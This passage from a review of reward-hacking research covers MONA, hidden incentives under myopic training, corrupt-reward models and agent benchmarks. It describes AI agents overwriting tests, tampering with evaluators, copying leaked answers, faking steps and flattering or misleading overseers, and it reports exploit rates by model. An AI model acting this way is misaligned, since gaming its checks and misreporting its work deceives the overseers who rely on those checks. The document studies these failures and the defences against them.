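Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks on this task with PPO. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated the final rates from the data they released. The ordinary agents hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time, while MONA agents never hacked it and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. These rates confirm the published contrast, but they don't come from an independent training run.

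MONA could have succeeded only because its agents never discovered the hack. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera, and training removed the behaviour. However, the approval in this task already encoded the right behaviour, so the results provide little evidence about how to obtain good approval.

### Which hacks lose their reward

Farquhar and colleagues express the safety argument as a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over a variable if controlling that variable could increase the reward that training credits to its current action. At each step, an ordinary agent has control incentives over all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has them only over the current step's state, reward and approval.

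MONA therefore removes the training incentive for any hack whose first step increases only later rewards. Trivial tests, coded summaries and blocked cameras are all examples. These hacks are possible only when an action affects the next state and a reward comes later. They can occur in as few as two turns, even if the replies are deterministic.

Optimising one step at a time does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the coding task, the model could still write code that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. An assistant could flatter a user who rated it immediately. The agent also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting it explain its actions can make single-step hacking more likely.

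The boundary between single-step and multi-step hacks depends on how designers divide the task. If the model wrote the tests and the code in one message, the trivial-test hack would be single-step, and MONA would not prevent it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately, as long as no single step could do unacceptable harm. With very capable agents, limiting harm in this way could require very short steps.

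A multi-step hack can also persist if its first step earns a high immediate reward. For example, a flattering message may raise the next rating and make the customer less critical for the rest of the conversation. Training rewards only the higher rating, but it reinforces the flattery that causes both effects.

Farquhar and colleagues say they cannot prove that a shorter horizon rules out a given class of hacks. They give an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns a total reward of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. A short-sighted agent can stumble into a long-term hack, just as it can stumble into a good long-term strategy. They argue that this is much less dangerous than training that searches for a hack. Their argument is convincing for hacks that need several precise and otherwise useless steps, but less so for flattery, where the same behaviour earns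 the immediate reward and sets up the later one.

The theorem also covers only what this training rewards. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model might still carry out multi-step hacks because of a character it acquired elsewhere in training.

### Outcomes that leak back through approval

The theorem assumes that later states do not affect the approval for the current step. Farquhar and colleagues used the loan task to test what happens without that assumption. They had a frozen copy of the model read each summary and make a decision, then used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary.

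The model could no longer benefit from coordinating with its own later decisions, but it learned to influence the frozen copy instead. As before, it hid nationality in the tone of its summaries, and switching nationality changed the decisions.

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| How the overseer sets approval | What can go wrong |
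|---|---|
| Predicts whether the step would help the overseer finish the task | Rejects good plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | Misses benefits that the overseer can't foresee |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a successful hack and report only a high score |
| Finishes the task personally, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
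| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish in reality | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, and they say their main experiments use this kind of approval. The frozen copy in the loan task resembles the fourth method.

The third method shows why accurate predictions can be unsafe. Traders in a market on loan decisions might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without learning why it would succeed. The requirement that the overseer see why a step is useful protects the designers, and better forecasting can remove it.

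Human overseers could leak outcomes in a less obvious way. Raters who review finished conversations might notice that a certain kind of message usually comes before high star ratings. If they start approving such messages without understanding the connection, measured outcomes affect the next round of training. But overseers who never learn from results will keep repeating their mistakes.

### When the overseer cannot see the value of a step

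In the earlier example of the broken order, asking for the order number solves the problem 76% of the time and guessing solves it 60%. If the overseer wrongly believes that few customers will answer and estimates the success rate of asking at 50%, a MONA assistant learns to guess. Its success rate is then 16 percentage points lower than if it had learned to ask, and collecting more conversations won't fix this unless the overseer changes their mind. A critic trained on outcomes would eventually correct the mistake.

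Such losses can accumulate. If the reward plus approval is within $e$ of $Q^\pi$ for every action, the bound for critics from the section on hierarchical training applies, so the MONA policy can fall short of the expert by up to $2He$.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the drawback with AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. One of its moves looked like a blunder to top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. A program trained with MONA would probably not have learned that move, because no human overseer would have approved it. In Go the reward is exactly right, so MONA would only have made the program weaker. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, and advised better monitoring first.

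A compromise is to count the measured rewards from the next few turns and use approval only for what comes after. This lets the agent discover short plans that the overseer didn't foresee, but also hacks that fit within those turns. In a version of the camera task where the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, it could be trained with a longer horizon without learning the hack. Designers of real systems don't know how many steps the shortest hack will take, so they would have to keep the horizon conservatively short.

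Heath tested whether a learned model could supply the approval in the camera task. One classifier predicted the probability that the agent would behave as intended, another predicted the probability that it would hack the reward, and approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run with calibrated classifiers, the agent never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

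This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails the task has few chances to hack it. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of Heath's configurations had only one run. The second classifier also has to learn what a hack looks like, whereas MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognise one. No published work seems to test learned approval of this kind on long tasks with language model agents.

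### Myopic training that still rewards changing the future

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that setting the discount factor to zero can fail to make training myopic. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. For example, if an assistant's curt replies drive difficult customers away, its later prompts become easier. Training on single replies normally gives the assistant no credit for that. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive to cause this kind of shift hidden when the learner behaves as if the incentive did not exist, and they ask what can reveal it.

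In one of their tests, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. Its reward is

$$r_t=\mathbf 1[\text{it cooperated at }t-1]-\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[\text{it cooperates at }t]-\tfrac12,$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Cooperating costs 0.5 now and adds 1 to the next reward. A myopic agent should therefore always defect, even though constant defection averages −0.5 and constant cooperation averages 0. Cooperation stands in for any unwanted investment in future inputs.

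A simple policy-gradient method with a discount factor of zero learned to defect, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each agent's updates were still myopic, but selection between agents favoured those that had set up better rewards for themselves.

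Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, sometimes failed without any selection. In three of five runs with a discount factor of zero, the agent cooperated about 80–90% of the time. It couldn't observe its previous action, so it credited current cooperation with the benefit of past cooperation. The action it takes most often usually follows itself, so the agent usually earns −0.5 for defecting while it mostly defects and 0 for cooperating while it mostly cooperates.

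The first term of the reward depends only on the context, so it is the same for every reply to a given prompt. GRPO would cancel this term by comparing replies to the same prompt, and should therefore avoid this error.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices changed what users liked and which users stayed. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but users' interests and the mix of users both shifted faster, and interests shifted further overall. The simulation guaranteed some shift with either training method, so the result shows only how much population-based training increased it.

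The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so when one learner improves the next state, another learner gets the benefit. This brought cooperation close to the level seen without selection in most versions of the dilemma, although one small population with frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well in the news simulation.

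The same problem could affect MONA. If a developer trains ten MONA agents and keeps the one with the highest total return, that choice favours multi-step hacks even though no training update rewarded them. Choosing once among ten agents is weak selection, but copying the winner and repeating this many times would resemble population-based training. Ranking the agents by total approval would not fully solve this, because an agent could still score well by steering towards situations where approval is easy to earn. A safer comparison would give all agents the same histories and have the overseer judge only their next steps.

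## Agents that can reach their own evaluator

An agent with access to files, code and a network may be able to change the tests, logs or scoring function that determine its measured reward. Optimising one step at a time, as MONA does, does not prevent this when a single step can both change the evaluator and earn the changed score.

In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), researchers trained a model on coding problems in an environment where its code could overwrite the tests, and the model learned to overwrite them. They present the environment as a test bed rather than a typical production system, since developers could deny write access. An episode there can be one turn long, so a model can learn this behavior without a long horizon or an unpredictable user.

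### The corrupt-reward MDP

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, add one element to an ordinary MDP. Each state has a corruption function $C_s$, which turns the true reward into the reward the agent observes:

$$\tilde r(s)=C_s\big(r(s)\big).$$

In most states $C_s$ leaves the reward unchanged. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so in that state $C_s$ gives the maximum reward whatever the true reward is. The model covers accidents like this one, as well as deliberate hijacking of the reward signal and badly specified rewards.

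Skalse and colleagues point out that the observed and true rewards in this model are what they call the proxy and true rewards, so reward tampering is a special case of reward hacking. Other researchers distinguish tampering from gaming a reward that works as designed. Skalse and colleagues consider the distinction imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalise every form of tampering if the state recorded its effects.

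Return to the shop that computes its score from a field marked "resolved", which the assistant can set without refunding anybody. Suppose an honest attempt at a refund succeeds 70% of the time and sets the field only when it succeeds. If the assistant instead sets the field itself with probability $p$, its returns are

$$J_{\tilde r}=0.7+0.3p,\qquad J_r=0.7-0.7p.$$

Every increase in $p$ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, so the rewards are a hackable pair. If the shop removes the assistant's write access, $p$ is always zero and the field is correct under every remaining policy. The two rewards are then equivalent, even though the formula for the score is the same. Access control therefore works by shrinking the set of policies, which is one of the few ways around Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues.

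### What an agent can learn from corrupt scores

Everitt and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, even an agent that aims for the true reward can't work out which scores to distrust. For any environment with rewards between 0 and 1, they construct a second one in which each true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and a different corruption produces the same observed scores. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves identically in both. If it earns a true return of $G$ over $t$ steps in the first, it earns $t-G$ in the second.

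Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest possible returns in the first environment. The best return in the mirror image is $t-m$. The agent's regret is how far it falls short of the best policy, and its regrets in the two environments add up to

$$(M-G)+\big((t-m)-(t-G)\big)=M-m.$$

At least one of them is therefore $(M-m)/2$ or more. Choosing the environment where $M-m$ is largest shows that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

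Limiting reward corruption to a few states may not protect an agent. Everitt and colleagues describe environments in which only two states are corrupt, high rewards are common and the agent can reach any state in one step. An ordinary agent can still lose nearly all the reward it could have earned, because the state that looks best may be corrupt. An agent that knows about the corruption and tries to infer the true reward can also lose nearly all of it. Each action leads straight to one state, so the environment is in effect a bandit with one arm per state. The agent fails because it can select its own corrupt feedback, which doesn't require a long plan here.

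Their remedy is decoupled feedback, in which the agent can learn the reward of a state while in a different state. If at most $q$ states distort what the agent sees, it can learn the true reward of any state it can observe from a known safe state or from more than $2q$ states. In the second case, a majority of the reports must be right. For the shop, this could mean an auditor who checks a sample of tickets against bank records that the assistant can't edit. The guarantee fails if the assistant can reach the auditor's records too.

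*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski et al., 2019) shows that an agent can also detect corrupt rewards if they are sufficiently "spiky", roughly meaning that they stand out from the rewards of nearby states. This approach is less promising for pass-or-fail tests, because a faked pass gets the same score as a real one.

### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often language model agents take such opportunities when an honest solution is available. The agent gets a shell, a Python interpreter and a folder of files, but no network. It has 15 minutes per task, and its instructions do not mention evaluation or monitoring. There are four families of tasks with six steps each: building a data pipeline, tracing a fault through service logs, speeding up a program, and reconstructing a dataset from scattered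 files.

A grader outside the agent's environment recomputes the right answer, and a separate set of fixed rules checks the agent's log for six kinds of exploit. Skipping or faking required steps made up 31% of exploits, using leaked answers or metadata 24%, and tampering with the evaluation 19%. The rest were exploiting weak format checks, fitting only the visible tests, and disrupting the evaluation. Most exploits therefore left the evaluator unchanged. A run can count as an exploit even if its answer is correct, as when OpenAI's o3 found precomputed answers near its input files and copied them.

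The table gives the share of runs that were correct and the share that contained an exploit. In the hard variants, the honest solution takes more work.

| Model | Correct | Exploits, standard tasks | Exploits, hard variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
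| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining data. V3's later training relied mainly on example answers, while R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's exploit rate was far higher than V3's in all four task families. Thaman calls this strong evidence of an association, but not a clean test of reinforcement learning, because all of the later training differs. The lack of supervised training might also explain why R1-Zero hacks more.

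Thaman finds the same pattern at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, where models trained mainly for reasoning had higher rates. The Anthropic evidence is weak because it compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the later Claude Sonnet 4.5, and any improvement between releases could explain the gap.

Only the large differences in the table deserve much weight. Each model had at most 60 single steps and 35 chains of steps in any one family, so a single exploit would be at least about 1.1% of runs. The published rates for DeepSeek-V3 by family are 0.4% to 0.8%, so they can't be simple proportions of those runs. Thaman also checked 50 unflagged runs by hand and found no missed exploits, but a sample that small can't rule out a miss rate of 5%, which is about the average exploit rate in the table.

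### Do longer tasks bring more hacking?

Thaman also linked steps into chains of up to seven, in which later steps depend on the output of earlier ones. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps and somewhat more common in chains of three or four. Exploit rates rose sharply at five steps, to an average of 8.1%, then levelled off or fell slightly. This is the closest available test of whether a longer horizon leads to more hacking, but it doesn't separate the effect of horizon from those of opportunity or difficulty.

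A longer chain gives an agent more chances to cheat, so the share of chains with cheating can rise even if the agent's behaviour at each step stays the same. An agent that cheated on 2% of steps, whatever the chain's length, would cheat at least once in 9.6% of five-step chains and 13.2% of seven-step chains.

The fifth step is also the first in every family that the grader checks against data or limits the agent can't access, so the agent can no longer confirm its own work. Thaman attributes the jump to this change, and the levelling off afterwards fits that explanation better than a steady accumulation of opportunities. Chains of much smaller tasks showed a similar trend, with an average of 2.3% at length five. The agent can largely check those tasks itself, so hidden checks may not be the full explanation, though accumulated opportunities still could be.

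The samples are also small. Each model ran five chains of each length, for a total of 65 per length across the 13 models, so 8.1% is about five chains. A cleaner experiment would end every chain with the same step, vary only the number of easy steps before it, and compare the exploit rates on that last step.

The hard variants have the same number of steps, but the median honest solution takes 23 tool calls instead of 12. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, which supports Thaman's view that agents take shortcuts when honest work takes more effort by comparison. But these variants also have larger inputs, tighter time and memory limits and more hidden checks. Thaman says that the opportunities for exploits are unchanged, but the hard variants contain extra decoys, which the paper elsewhere lists among the evaluation-related material that agents might use.

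Evidence from other long tasks has similar problems. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth et al., 2026) had agents write systems ranging from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests of single features, while hidden tests checked those features in combination. The paper measured hacking as the difference between the two pass rates. The 90th percentile of this gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. But an agent can also fail the hidden tests because it lacks the skill to make a large system work. Weaker models had larger gaps, which is consistent with lack of skill being part of the cause.

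*SWE-Marathon* (2026) gives plausible reasons why task length could affect reward hacking. Agents that work for hours have time to inspect files and tests, and attempted exploits used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task. Of the 20 tasks audited, 15 had at least one run with an attempted exploit, but none of the exploits earned any reward.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) comes closer to varying the horizon alone, because the agent plays a series of games and remembers the earlier ones. Models often needed several games to discover an exploit, and they almost always reused it after the first time. A longer history therefore gives an agent time to find a hack and then reuse it. However, reuse may be common simply because the runs that contain one hack come from models that are more inclined to hack.

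### Removing the access

Thaman tested four protections: giving the agent access only to the files it needs, randomising intermediate outputs, verifying each step, and isolating the grader behind strict format checks. Together they cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of correct runs fell only slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Used alone, isolating the grader lowered the exploit rate most, to 3.8%, and limiting file access lowered it to 4.1%. The 6.5% starting rate doesn't match the standard-task rates in the table, which average 4.6%.

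As the "resolved" example suggests, these protections work by removing policies, not by changing what the model would do if it had access. They also take less effort than relying on the agent's stated reasoning to reveal exploits. Among models that show their reasoning, 28% of exploits came with no explicit rationale. Thaman expects diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits.

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured evaluator tampering more directly, using agents that train machine learning models. In about half of their runs, the agents tried to change how the environment computed or reported their score. Locking the evaluator eliminated these attempts but made runs 25% to 31% longer at the median. It also didn't stop agents from reaching the test data during training, which needed a separate defence.

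Access to the evaluator matters even more for agents that modify the software they run in. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that later versions of such an agent inherit these modifications, so one act of tampering can persist and combine with others. An action can therefore affect states long after the episode that rewarded it.

### Training language models in gridworlds

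The benchmarks above test finished models, so they can't show what happens when training rewards an exploit. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) trains models on text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small environments from 2017. In some of these environments, the reward the agent observes differs from a hidden reward that measures what the designers want.

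In one environment, the agent should water tomatoes, but it can instead tamper by using a bucket that makes every plant look watered. Without any training on the task, GPT-5-mini had an observed reward of 13.3 and a hidden reward of 3.4, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct had 5.0 for both. Çağatan and Zhao consider GPT-5-mini's gap consistent with exploiting the observations. But their prompts gave neither the goal nor the reward, so a model could have reached the bucket without trying to raise a score. In another environment, they found that a model walked onto an off-switch because it mistook the switch for an item to collect.

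They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters using GRPO, with a small KL penalty and episodes of up to 50 moves. The four training environments didn't include the tomato task, so the study doesn't show whether training teaches a model to tamper. In two of the four, the observed reward was a faulty proxy. In Absent Supervisor, taking a forbidden shortcut lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps, but it earns reward for entering squares marked with arrows, so it can collect reward by moving back and forth over one of them.

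| Environment | Model size | Observed reward, before → after | Hidden reward, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 7 billion | −50 → about 25 | −56 → about 10 |
| Absent Supervisor | 14 billion | −63 → about 40 | −63 → about 25 |
| Boat Race | 7 billion | −24 → about 22 | −23 → about 0 |
| Boat Race | 14 billion | −35 → about 22 | −29 → about 0 |

(One of the three 7-billion-parameter runs on Absent Supervisor stalled, and the table leaves it out. The 14-billion-parameter runs stopped before they had fully converged.)

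Training opened a gap between the two rewards, and the models learned the shortcut and the back-and-forth loop. But the hidden reward also rose substantially, which contradicts Çağatan and Zhao's summary that training fails to improve it. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking requires a policy worse than the reference policy, so these runs don't qualify, though they would under a looser definition that compares the trained policy with what the designers wanted.

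Çağatan and Zhao blame a failure to explore, saying the models settle on a rewarding strategy before they find the safe one. They tried credit for single steps, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer history and a bonus for more random outputs, but none of these fixed the problem.

A simpler explanation is that the safe strategy would have earned the models little or no extra observed reward. On Absent Supervisor, the largest model's observed reward was already close to the estimated maximum of 40. On Boat Race, a larger model that completed laps without training earned an observed reward of 24, only slightly more than the 22 from the loop. Better exploration can't fix this, because the safe and unsafe strategies would still earn nearly the same observed reward.

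### Newer models and protected evaluators

Most models in Thaman's benchmark date from 2024 and 2025. Tests of later models, including some where the agent couldn't modify the evaluator, have found much higher rates. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents, among them Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, prediction problems with a read-only evaluator and a flaw in the data. In one task, records from the same source appeared in both the training and the test data, so the agent could look up part of an answer instead of predicting it. Doing so raised the public test score but didn't help on new data.

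Language model judges classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking, with rates ranging from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Half of the prompts contained only a request for a high score, so an agent could reasonably think the user wanted it to use the overlap. The other half included a warning against such shortcuts, but the rate was only slightly lower, at 54.0% compared with 60.2%. Locking an evaluator prevents tampering, but its score can still be a poor proxy.

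*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that, across 97 tasks, recent Opus and Sonnet models reached answers without doing the work in about one run in eight, and GPT-Sol did so in about half its runs. In most of these cases, the answer matched the reference but did not appear in anything the agent had run or read. An agent might produce such an answer from memory, without access to the evaluator, though it would still have failed to do the task.

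These figures don't show that newer models hack more than older ones. *CheatBench* (2026) finds that current agents often cheat across ten kinds of task, and that the results depend on the wording of the task, the agent's permissions, the grader's behaviour and the surrounding software. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) advises against pooling rates from different studies or reading them as an effect of model size. To measure a trend, researchers would have to run old and new models on the same tasks with the same access.
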